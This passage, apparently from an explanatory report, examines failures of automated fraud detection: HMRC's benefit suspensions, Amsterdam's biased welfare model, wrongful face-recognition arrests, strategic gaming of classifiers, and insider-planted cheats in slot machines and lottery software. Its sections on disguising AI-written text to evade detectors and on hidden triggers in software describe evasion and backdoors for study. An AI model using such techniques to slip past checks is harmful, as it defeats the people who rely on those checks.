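A precision of 39 per cent is well above the 15 per cent of the invented benefits agency. The problem was that HMRC stopped payments as soon as a claim was flagged. At that precision, doing so makes sense only if the benefit of stopping a wrong payment is at least about 1.6 times the harm of stopping a right one. HMRC's assessment had described the harm to eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden". Since March 2026, HMRC has checked PAYE first and given claimants a month to reply before suspending payments.

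The pilot was a reasonable test of the travel records and the PAYE check together. Staff agreed at a workshop to drop the check, which left HMRC with a different tool whose error rate nobody had measured. HMRC's internal auditors found that no senior official was responsible for the scheme.

Bad data can also mislead officials before they have flagged anyone. In March 2026 Mehmet Oz, who runs the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), announced a fraud investigation into New York's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He said the programme had provided personal care, such as help with bathing and meals, to some 5 million people in a year. CMS admitted in April that the real number was about 450,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration admits a glaring error* (2026). CMS said it had misidentified how New York applies billing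 codes, and did not blame an AI tool.

WXXI News' *Trump administration admits to overestimating New York Medicaid personal care by tenfold* (2026) reports a different explanation from Michael Kinnucan, the policy analyst who first questioned the figure. He thinks CMS added up monthly counts of recipients, so it counted someone who received care all year as 12 people. That is consistent with the size of the error, since about 417,000 people a month over 12 months comes to 5 million. CMS has not confirmed his explanation.

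Whatever caused the error, the number should have looked wrong, because it implied that nearly three-quarters of everyone enrolled needed help with washing or eating. Oz called that level "unheard of" and took it as a reason to suspect New York, but it was at least as good a reason to suspect the spreadsheet. The mistake doesn't clear the programme, however. Izaguirre and Neumeister (2026) report in *US Justice Department accuses New York state of letting fraud flourish* that the Justice Department sued in June over one of the programme's home-care contracts. The suit alleges a sham bidding process, a claim that doesn't depend on how many people received care.

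### Bias that survived careful design

Amsterdam's welfare office knew about the earlier scandals and wanted to avoid another. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would take over the initial screening of welfare applications and pick out those worth investigating. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations, with more of them justified. It chose a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. The city also gave its code and test results to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

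Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that judging whether a case was worth investigating was partly subjective.

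Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications and had investigators re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
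| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Most of the table shows the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse. The last row shows the reverse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Each row uses a definition of fairness that somebody defends, and no adjustment can satisfy all of them when the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled worth investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch. If a model had, say, 60 per cent recall and a 30 per cent false positive rate in both groups, then by Bayes' rule 75 per cent of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would be correct, but only 64 per cent of those on Dutch applicants. The base rates came from officials' judgements, so the officials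 may have caused part of the difference between the groups.

The city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged (the second row), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its engineers reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, they gave less weight to those of people with non-Western nationalities and more to those of people with Western nationalities. They did the opposite among the cases labelled fine. The gap between the groups almost vanished. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

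In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the reweighting had widened a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tested for.

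The model flagged too many people because the engineers had trained it on data full of suspicious cases, and the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged about one in eight of them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 22 per cent roughly one time in eight. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". The pilot's 1,600 applications were too few to settle much more than that, and he wanted another 12 months of testing.

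Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He said later that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

Caseworkers then went back to screening applicants. The city had measured their bias too, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot was also a decision to keep a biased process. He has a point, since the city had evidence against both methods and acted only on the evidence against the software. The better argument for stopping is that the model sent more people to investigators without finding more errors, so it would not have been worth using even if it were fair.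 But accounts disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so even that comparison is uncertain.

### A lead treated as proof

Some failures happen without any fault in the software. The list of candidates from a face search will often include an innocent person, and the harm comes when an officer treats the top candidate as an identification.

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a US research group, counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests after face matches by September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, most of them involving Black people. Neither count can be turned into an error rate, because US police seldom have to disclose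 when they have used face recognition. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says that some police deliberately keep it out of their notes.

The latest of these cases to reach court suggests that simple checks would have caught the mistake. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee, at gunpoint. Detectives about 1,200 miles away in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had stolen from banks using forged identity cards. Lipps's lawsuit says that they ran the photograph from one of the cards through the facial recognition program Clearview AI and obtained a warrant based on the match. It also says that the lead detective didn't check her bank or travel records, which would have placed her in Tennessee, and overlooked a tattoo on her neck that the thief didn't have. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. By then, according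 to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings. The city has acknowledged errors in the investigation, but the details above are still allegations.

A face search on grainy footage listed Robert Dillon as a possible match for a man who tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, in 2023. Dillon lives more than 300 miles away. In his lawsuit, described in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, he says that the investigator ignored a report that the suspect was a regular customer and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application.

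The police reply that they had more than a match. Two witnesses picked Dillon out from a set of similar photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. But their identifications are mostly not independent confirmation, because the software selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage, and a witness who remembers that man will tend to choose Dillon too, guilty or not. The ACLU, whose lawyers represent Dillon, makes this argument about several earlier arrests in Detroit.

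A witness's identification is weaker evidence when the suspect resembles the culprit, and the odds form of Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much weaker. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80 per cent of the time. An ordinary innocent person in a line-up of six might be picked one time in six, so being picked would multiply the odds of guilt by nearly five. If an innocent lookalike is picked half the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Checking an alibi against phone records or bank statements is worth more than a second opinion about a face, because those records don't depend on what the person looks like.

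Written rules haven't prevented these arrests. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for cheque fraud at a bank he could show he hadn't visited. The judge said the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Vizcay Osorio alleges that the detective's department already had a policy against using a face recognition match as identification.

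### Why reviewers go along with a flag

People made the harmful decisions in all these cases, except in the early period in Michigan. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making and that staff had suspended each of the 23,794 claims by hand. This was probably true, but having staff make the decisions did little to help the families.

Two biases could explain why reviewers let errors through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence because the tool has already given a score. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the tool when its output fits a stereotype about someone's group, and to discount it when it doesn't.

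An incident in Reno, Nevada, looks like a clear case of automation bias. In 2023 a casino's face recognition system matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying a driving licence that showed his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. A police officer arrested him anyway, and speculated that he had an accomplice at the state's licensing office, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

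*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people trust software too much. Participants were given a prediction to use in a decision, along with information that cast doubt on it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the experiments with 605 and 904 participants, people didn't follow the algorithm more often than the expert. The larger of these did find selective adherence, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from software or from a person.

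The researchers then repeated the test on 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They suggest the timing mattered, because the country had just been through a scandal in which the authorities used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over it, which presumably put civil servants on their guard.

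This finding is only partly reassuring. The experiment tested whether officials trust an algorithm more than an expert, so it doesn't rule out that they trust both too much. It also gave them the contrary information, whereas a caseworker with a stack of flags has to look for it and may be tempted not to. HMRC's temporary staff needn't have had any special faith in computers to suspend thousands of eligible families. They had a travel record that pointed to emigration and, once the PAYE check was removed, no evidence to the contrary.

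*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that examiners who investigate fraud for US federal agencies rely too heavily on risk scores and drift towards the kinds of fraud they already know. Ugale, who runs the Program Integrity Alliance, a non-profit that works on public spending, sees both as predictable results of making decisions under pressure, not failures of judgement. It follows that telling examiners to be careful won't do much, and that agencies should test the examiner and the tool together. The Dutch results suggest that over-reliance on software is less inevitable than he implies, but his remedy still holds up. HMRC's pilot gave good results because it tested the travel records with experienced staff, and the expansion went wrong when HMRC changed the staff and what they checked.

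Even good reviewers miss many errors when most flags are false. The invented agency sends its caseworkers 58,500 flags, 49,500 of them on honest claimants. Suppose the caseworkers recognise every real fraud and correctly clear 90 per cent of the honest claimants. They still record 4,950 honest people as fraudsters, alongside 9,000 real ones, so more than a third of the agency's confirmed frauds are mistakes. To cut that share to about 5 per cent, they would have to clear 99 per cent of the honest claimants.

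### When reviewers do catch mistakes

People can do better than this. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who answered calls to a child abuse hotline and used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they could compare each score with what the caller had said and with the family's records.

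HMRC had thought the PAYE check too complicated for its temporary staff, but in late October 2025 it trained them to do a simplified version and applied it to the claims it had suspended. By the middle of November this had restored 5,327 payments, 22 per cent of the total. The simplified check was less thorough and tended to favour the claimant, so it may have let some ineligible people through, but it would have spared thousands of families a suspension if HMRC had used it before stopping payments.

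Reviewers therefore most need evidence that didn't come from the tool. The police in West Fargo, the city next to Fargo, saw the same match for Angela Lipps and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to her lawsuit. The outcome depended on whether a police department required other evidence. Amsterdam's investigators, who can ask for bank statements, find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. A second caseworker who only rereads the row of data behind a score would be much less likely to notice that the score is wrong.

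Collecting such evidence takes time. If the invented agency allows 20 minutes for each of its 58,500 flags, it needs about 12 full-time caseworkers. If it allows two hours, enough to get payslips and phone an employer, it needs about 70. An agency that bought the tool to save on staff will be tempted to allow only 20 minutes. HMRC opened about 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August 2025 and more than 5,000 in one week of October, so its staff can't have had much time to think about each one.

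Reviewers also need to be able to reject a tool's result. If they have to ask a supervisor first, that is a safeguard only if the supervisor is willing to disregard the tool. The hotline staff could override a score, but they had to ask. The Reno officer had doubts about the licence in Killinger's pocket and phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and establish his identity from his fingerprints.

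### The files nobody opens

All of this concerns people a tool has flagged. Better training, more time and more independence would help the invented agency's caseworkers clear the warehouse worker, but wouldn't help them find any of the 1,000 frauds in files they have no reason to open.

HMRC's earlier checks had this weakness for years. They mostly caught parents who had told another part of HMRC that they were leaving the country, and did not reliably find those who had told nobody. A family could claim for a newborn and hear nothing more from HMRC until the child was 16. Staff couldn't have discovered the gap from the cases they were given, however carefully they reviewed them. HMRC found it by using a new source of data.

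False accusations are much easier to notice than missed violations because the victims complain. HMRC took more than 22,500 calls about the suspended payments and realised within weeks that something was wrong. People who have moved to Spain and are still being paid are unlikely to report it. A wrongful arrest can also hide a missed violation, because police who believe they have caught the thief have little reason to keep looking for the real one.

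If an agency fixes only the errors that people complain about, it will tend to make its tool more lenient without knowing how much it is missing. HMRC's check now leaves out claimants from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic of Ireland. That is sensible, because nine in ten of the Northern Irish claimants it investigated were eligible. But 82 of them weren't, and the check will no longer pick up a parent who moves from Belfast to Dublin.

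## How the people being policed adapt to a detection tool

People who know or guess what a detection tool checks can adapt to it. Some start following the rules, while others evade the tool by changing only what it checks. The tool's error rates therefore depend partly on how people respond to it, and an agency can't fully measure that response before using the tool.

### A game between the agency and the claimant

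Spam filters were an early example. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how simple filters worked well until spammers began padding their emails with innocent words. Engineers updated the filters, and the spammers found new tricks. The paper models this as a game in which the spammer loses something with each feature of a message he changes. He looks for the set of changes that will get his message through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if he gains more than he loses. He can't change everything, because an email that no longer advertises his product is useless to him.

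Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out a more general version. The agency publishes a scoring rule, f. A person whose true features are x can present different features, x′, at a cost of c(x, x′). If avoiding a flag is worth B to him, he chooses the x′ that maximises

B × (1 if f(x′) is below the threshold, otherwise 0) − c(x, x′)

He therefore changes his claim only if he can get below the threshold for less than B. Dalvi and colleagues assume that only the guilty adapt, whereas Hardt and colleagues allow everyone to. The second assumption suits benefit claims better, because honest claimants also want to avoid a review.

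Suppose the invented agency is considering two features, either of which it could use alone to flag claims. The first is a missing landlord's phone number on the form. The second is a mismatch between the wages on the form and the wages the employer reported. Avoiding a review is worth £500 to a fraudster. Filling in a phone number takes effort he values at £5, while getting an employer to report false wages costs £1,000.

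| | Blank phone number | Wage mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged among last year's claims | 8,000 of 10,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| Precision on last year's claims | 17% | 13% |
| Cost of removing the feature | £5 | £1,000 |
| Frauds flagged once every fraudster knows the rule | 0 | 6,000 |

The phone number looks like a better feature than the wage mismatch on last year's claims. Once every fraudster knows the rule, though, the phone number flags only honest people who haven't heard about it. Some fraudsters wouldn't find out, but the wage mismatch becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of the 8,000 respond to the rule.

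Most tools add up scores from several features, so the agency also has to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose the tool flags claims that score at least 0.80, and the wage mismatch and the blank space each add 0.50. A fraudulent claim with both scores 1.00, but the fraudster can remove the blank space for £5, which lowers the score to 0.50, and the tool no longer flags the claim. If the mismatch instead adds 0.85 and the blank space 0.10, the same change only lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.85, and the tool still flags the claim. The agency should give features that are expensive to change enough weight that cheap changes can't bring a fraudulent claim below the threshold.

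How hard a feature is to change can't be the only criterion for using it, though. Nationality is very hard to change, but that doesn't justify scoring people on it. Honest people may also be unable to correct a feature that fraudsters can't easily change. The warehouse worker, for example, can fill in a phone number but can't make her employer file its payroll on time.

### Better records and forged ones

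Some people respond to a detection tool by doing what the agency wants. A taxpayer who hears that the tax authority looks for unsupported expenses may start keeping his receipts, and his score falls because his return has become more reliable. Another taxpayer forges receipts, which lowers his score just as much but leaves his return wrong. Others break no rule but make a feature the tool uses less informative. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success in class. Parents could respond by buying books that nobody reads.

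An agency that sees only a fall in flags can't tell whether people have become more honest or better at hiding violations. Random audits can help it find out. If violations in the random sample fall along with the flags, compliance has probably improved, but if they hold steady, the tool is missing more of them.

Checking what people submit can also change whether lying is their best response. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who falls short of the lender's threshold. He can earn a credential, at a loss of 0.6 units, or overstate his assets, at a loss of 0.2. If the lender catches him lying, he ends up 2 units worse off than if it had accepted him. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, his expected loss from lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so he lies. With a 40 per cent chance it is 1.0, so he earns the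 credential. He switches at 20 per cent. A feature that is easy to fake can therefore still deserve weight if the agency verifies it often enough.

This result is theoretical and assumes that applicants know the detection rate and calculate accordingly, though someone who is behind on the rent may do neither. In the model, the best rate of checking is just high enough to deter people from faking, because checks sometimes lead to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation which doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsher penalties and fewer checks than is best for society. Public agencies can have the same bias, as HMRC did when it assessed its Child Benefit scheme.

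### Why last year's accuracy is too high

Suppliers usually test a tool on finished cases, in which people acted before the tool existed and so weren't responding to it. If f(x) is the tool's answer for a person with features x, and h(x) is the correct answer, the test measures how often f(x) = h(x). Once the tool is in use, people may change their features to x′ in response, so its accuracy is how often f(x′) = h(x). The two rates can differ greatly if violators can easily change the features the tool relies on.

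PRAC's estimate of how much pandemic fraud its engine would have flagged also doesn't account for fraudsters adapting to the engine. The fraudsters who applied for pandemic relief had no such engine to get past, and some would presumably have written their applications differently if it had been running.

Retraining solves part of the problem. If the invented agency retrains its model after fraudsters start filling in phone numbers, the model will rely less on blank phone fields and stop flagging honest people for them. But if the new model relies on another feature that is easy to change, the fraudsters can change that one too. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for handling ordinary drift aren't enough here, because they account for changes in the data over time but not for changes made in response to the tool.

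Retraining also suffers from the selective-labels problem, since nobody investigates the claims of people who evade the tool. If the engineers label those claims honest, the next model learns to let similar claims through. This would be data poisoning if someone arranged it on purpose. Random audits supply at least a few correctly labelled examples of what the current tool misses.

The agency could try to calculate in advance which rule will work best once people have adapted to it. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to do this when the costs of gaming the rule have a simple structure, such as when 50 extra books cost the price of 50 books. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an assumed cost for each change a spammer might make. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs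 were somewhat wrong.

Finding the best rule is NP-hard if there are no restrictions on how difficult or expensive it is for people to adapt, which means no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve can take too long. These are worst-case results, and an agency doesn't need a perfect rule. It will probably have more trouble finding out how difficult or expensive each change is for the people it polices, especially when changes are becoming easier or less expensive.

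### Cheaper forgeries

Agencies have long treated a payslip, an identity photograph or a familiar voice on the phone as fairly good evidence, partly because faking them took skill. AI tools have made all three easier to fake. ExecutiveGov's *SSA, Federal Partners Combatting Deepfake & AI-Driven Fraud* (2026) reports that criminals have used deepfakes (realistic artificial voices or images of people) to try to redirect US Social Security payments and to impersonate others. Some of the schemes used real employees' names. In FedScoop's *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration*, an official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation says fraudsters have tried to claim money held in failed banks using forged identities and documents, some with pictures of dead people. An audit official at the Export-Import Bank says his office assumes the fraudster is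 "always a few steps ahead".

The officials gave no counts of attempts or successes, so we can't tell from their descriptions how much fraud AI has added. Still, the descriptions suggest that agencies should reconsider how much to rely on documents that claimants supply. One alternative is to check with the Treasury. When someone changes the bank details on a Social Security account, the Social Security Administration asks the Treasury whether the new account looks legitimate. The check uses the Treasury's information about the account, which a convincing voice on the phone can't change. A Treasury official said at the same event that this check had stopped tens of millions of dollars in fraud. The Treasury also says that 99 per cent of government programmes have fully signed up to its Do Not Pay service, up from 4 per cent last year.

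The best measurements of how well a learned detector works against disguised material come from studies of tools that try to recognise AI-written text. These studies cover academic and other writing, not enforcement. Layton, Medeiros, Butler and Traynor presented one at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, according to FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026). They took about 6,000 papers submitted to security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write an AI version of each, and ran both sets through five commercial detectors.

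The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) reports false positive rates from 0.05 to 68.6 per cent and miss rates from 0.3 to 99.6 per cent across five detectors. Two performed well at first, but their reliability fell sharply after the researchers made a trivial change to the style of the AI text. Traynor concluded that such tools can't settle accusations against people whose careers are at stake.

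Detectors have done better in other tests. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reported false positive rates below 1 per cent for three commercial tools. The underlying study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found that one of them, Pangram, produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium-length and long passages. The Florida results are consistent with this, because tools differ and two of the five also did well on unaltered text.

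Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the same three products on 500-word passages, using the versions available in June 2026. The share of AI passages that each one missed rose sharply when the AI disguised its style:

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Ordinary AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed | Disguised scientific text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
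| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

A buyer who tested Pangram only on the ordinary AI passages would have measured 100 per cent recall. Epoch AI tried just one kind of disguise, so the table doesn't give the worst case.

Writing style is among the easiest features to change, far easier than an employer's wage record, so the results are most relevant to tools that judge letters, forms and scanned documents. Evaders also need feedback to learn what triggers a review. Someone who makes one claim a year gets little of it, but a group that files hundreds can compare the claims that got through with those that didn't. Evasion is therefore likely to help organised fraudsters most, while the tool keeps flagging amateurs and honest people with untidy records.

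### Whether to keep the rule secret

Agencies often respond by keeping their rules secret, as the DWP does with some of its model's criteria. In the game, a fraudster who doesn't know f can't calculate the x′ that would evade detection with the least effort, so he may change the wrong thing or decide it isn't worth trying. In the invented agency, secrecy could keep the blank phone number useful for detecting fraud for years.

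Hardt and colleagues reply that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because information about a rule may leak and outsiders can often work the rule out from the decisions. They accept that an agency may sometimes need secrecy to classify people well. Even then, secrecy also hides the agency's mistakes. If Michigan had published its rule for spreading wages evenly over a quarter, a lawyer for the unemployed could have spotted the flaw without seeing any case files.

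Secrecy also can't keep the rule from the engineers and contractors who built it, and it makes their knowledge more valuable. Learning about the phone number would save each of the 8,000 fraudsters up to £495, or nearly £4 million altogether, which gives somebody a good reason to bribe an engineer. Nobody would pay to learn about the wage mismatch, since removing it costs more than it gains. An agency that relies mainly on features that are costly to remove has less need for secrecy and less to lose from a leak.

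An agency can disclose part of how its detection tool works. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the agency can announce a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and people respond based on which rules they think are likely. Choosing the best set is NP-hard in general, so there is no simple formula for how much to reveal, but an agency can consider how a violator could use each piece of information.

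Agencies can publish error rates, the number of flags and what investigators found, including the figures for different groups, with little risk, because none of these would help a fraudster work out what to change. Publishing the threshold for police face searches would also carry little risk, though the Home Office has refused to disclose it. Knowing that the threshold is 0.80 wouldn't help a suspect already caught on CCTV, but an outsider could use the number to estimate how often the software picks the wrong person.

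An agency can usually name its main sources of data too. Telling claimants that it compares the wages they state with employers' reports encourages them to fill in forms accurately and lets them check those reports for mistakes. It needn't list the gaps in each source, because that information is more useful to evaders. Publishing how often it verifies documents may even reduce fraud if the rate is high enough, because a check deters only people who expect it. Announcing that it checks one document in a thousand would increase fraud.

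People facing a decision against them need to see the evidence, even if a few of them use it to learn how the tool works. The details most worth keeping secret are the exact weights on features that people can easily change and the names of the people chosen for the next random audit. Independent auditors should still have access to both, and they need the weights to find errors that claimants can't see.

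## How deliberate compromise differs from accidental failure

Giving auditors access to an agency's secrets helps only if the auditors are honest. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris was one of five people who reviewed electronic games for the Nevada Gaming Control Board, the state's casino regulator, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*. Manufacturers had to give the board their source code so its staff could check that each game worked as described. Even the casinos that bought the games couldn't see this code.

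### A cheat that inspectors installed

The board's field agents checked that slot machines were working correctly by connecting laptops to them. The Las Vegas Sun reported in January 1998 that Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed a cheat that made the machine pay a jackpot to anyone who bet coins in a particular sequence.

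More inspections would only have spread the cheat, because the agents were checking machines with equipment that Harris had altered. A rigged machine also presumably behaved normally for every player who didn't know the sequence.

Harris was caught because of a different fraud. By late 1994 he had written another program that predicted the results of some electronic games without any tampering. In January 1995 his accomplice, Reid McNeal, bought ten tickets for keno, a lottery-like game, at a casino in Atlantic City, New Jersey. One ticket matched all eight numbers, at odds of about 230,000 to 1, and won $100,000. McNeal asked for the money in cash but had no identification. State troopers went with him to his hotel room to get some and saw Harris there with a portable computer and literature about keno. Police arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas.

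The board asked prosecutors to bring charges over the slot machines in October 1995, almost nine months after the keno arrest, according to a timeline in the Las Vegas Sun. The board concluded that Harris and an accomplice had been stealing from Las Vegas casinos since 1993. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of slot cheating, and a Nevada judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. A prosecutor put the illegal jackpots at $42,000 or more, based on the group's tax forms, and said that nobody knew the real total.

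### An accident that looked like cheating

In July 2009 staff at another Las Vegas casino thought they had caught a cheat. John Kane had won seven jackpots in an hour and a half on a Game King video poker machine, two of them with exactly the same cards. An engineer from the Gaming Control Board checked the chips that held the machine's program and found no sign of tampering.

The manufacturer had released the program in 2002 with a series of subtle errors that laboratory testing and source code review both missed, and the errors had since spread to 99 programs in thousands of machines. With certain settings and an unusual series of button presses, a player could collect an old win again at a higher stake. Kane discovered this by accident in April 2009. The FBI later calculated that he had won more than $500,000 from eight casinos. His lawyer argued that he had only pressed buttons that players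 were entitled to press, and federal prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

Harris's cheat and the Game King bug both paid out when a player did something that ordinary players hardly ever do. Harris knew the sequence for his machines from the first day, but the bug did little harm for nearly seven years because, as far as anyone knows, nobody had discovered how to trigger it. Once Kane had worked out the steps, he could exploit the bug almost as easily as if he had planted it.

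### Average errors and chosen errors

If f(x) is again the tool's answer for case x and h(x) the correct one, an ordinary accuracy test measures

average error = share of ordinary cases for which f(x) ≠ h(x)

The more ordinary cases an accidental fault affects, the more it raises the tool's average error. Someone who deliberately compromises the tool wants wrong answers in cases they have chosen, and has every reason to leave the other answers alone. If the chosen cases are a share p of the total, the compromise changes the average error by at most p.

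If an engineer at the invented benefits agency exempts ten fraudulent claims made by his friends, the tool misses the nine it would have flagged. It now flags 8,991 of the 10,000 frauds instead of 9,000. Recall on those ten claims drops from 90 per cent to zero, but overall recall drops only from 90 per cent to 89.91 per cent, which nobody would notice.

Accidental errors can be very concentrated too. HMRC's travel records were wrong about most of the Northern Irish parents it investigated, but nobody had picked those parents out for gain. The people affected by an accident usually don't know about it in advance and can't arrange to be affected. A fault that applies to one claim in a million would affect about one claim a year at the agency by chance, but an insider who knows about it can make sure it applies to every claim his friends submit.

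Random testing is a poor way to find such rare faults. If a fault affects a share p of cases, a single random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the fault at least once, a tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation holds for small p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

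| Share of cases affected | Random tests for a 95% chance of meeting the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

The last row covers three years of claims at the invented agency. It also shows why the National Physical Laboratory's 3,914 searches could have produced no false matches even if the true rate was about one in 1,300.

The ten exempted claims are only slightly easier to find than that. An agency that never samples the same claim twice would have to investigate about 260,000 of the year's claims to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged claims, already a heavy burden, would have about a 10 per cent chance.

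Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are accurate only if the tests resemble real use and the tester recognises the fault when it appears.

### Three dates a year

Eddie Tipton's lottery fraud broke both assumptions. Tipton was director of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which organises games for US state lotteries, when police arrested him in 2015. He had also written software that chose winning numbers at random. In 2017 he confessed that in 2005 or 2006 he had installed code in it that let him predict the numbers.

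Forensic examiners took apart a number generator used in a 2007 draw in Wisconsin. They found that its results were predictable on 27 May, 23 November and 29 December if the date fell on a Wednesday or Saturday and the draw took place after 8 p.m.

On average, fewer than one day a year meets those conditions. Someone who ran test draws at random dates and times would hit them about once in 2,600 tries, so the 3/p rule gives roughly 7,700 tests. A laboratory that tested only during office hours would never hit them. Even a tester who ran a draw at the right moment would probably have noticed nothing, because predictable numbers look random to anyone who can't predict them.

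Lotteries in Colorado, Wisconsin, Kansas and Oklahoma all had rigged draws. Tipton's mistake was to buy a ticket himself, for an Iowa draw in December 2010 with an advertised prize of $16.5 million. Over the following year, several people tried to collect the money for an owner they wouldn't name. The Iowa Lottery doesn't allow anonymous claims and refused each time. In 2014 investigators released a shop's security video of the person buying the ticket, and people who knew Tipton recognised his voice.

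Tipton's first trial shows how hard it can be to explain a compromise even after finding the culprit. Prosecutors alleged that he had used a USB stick in November 2010 to install software that later erased itself. His lawyer replied that an examination of the computer had found no evidence of tampering. The jury convicted him, but Iowa's Supreme Court later threw out the conviction because the state had brought the charges too late. The date conditions gave prosecutors a much stronger case. Tipton pleaded guilty to further charges in 2017, was sentenced to up to 25 years and served five. He has since claimed that he was pressured into confessing, though examiners had found the date conditions more than a year before he confessed.

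### When two checks fail together

An obvious response to a weak check is to add a second one. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their misses are unrelated, then only 1 per cent of faults get past both. The general formula is

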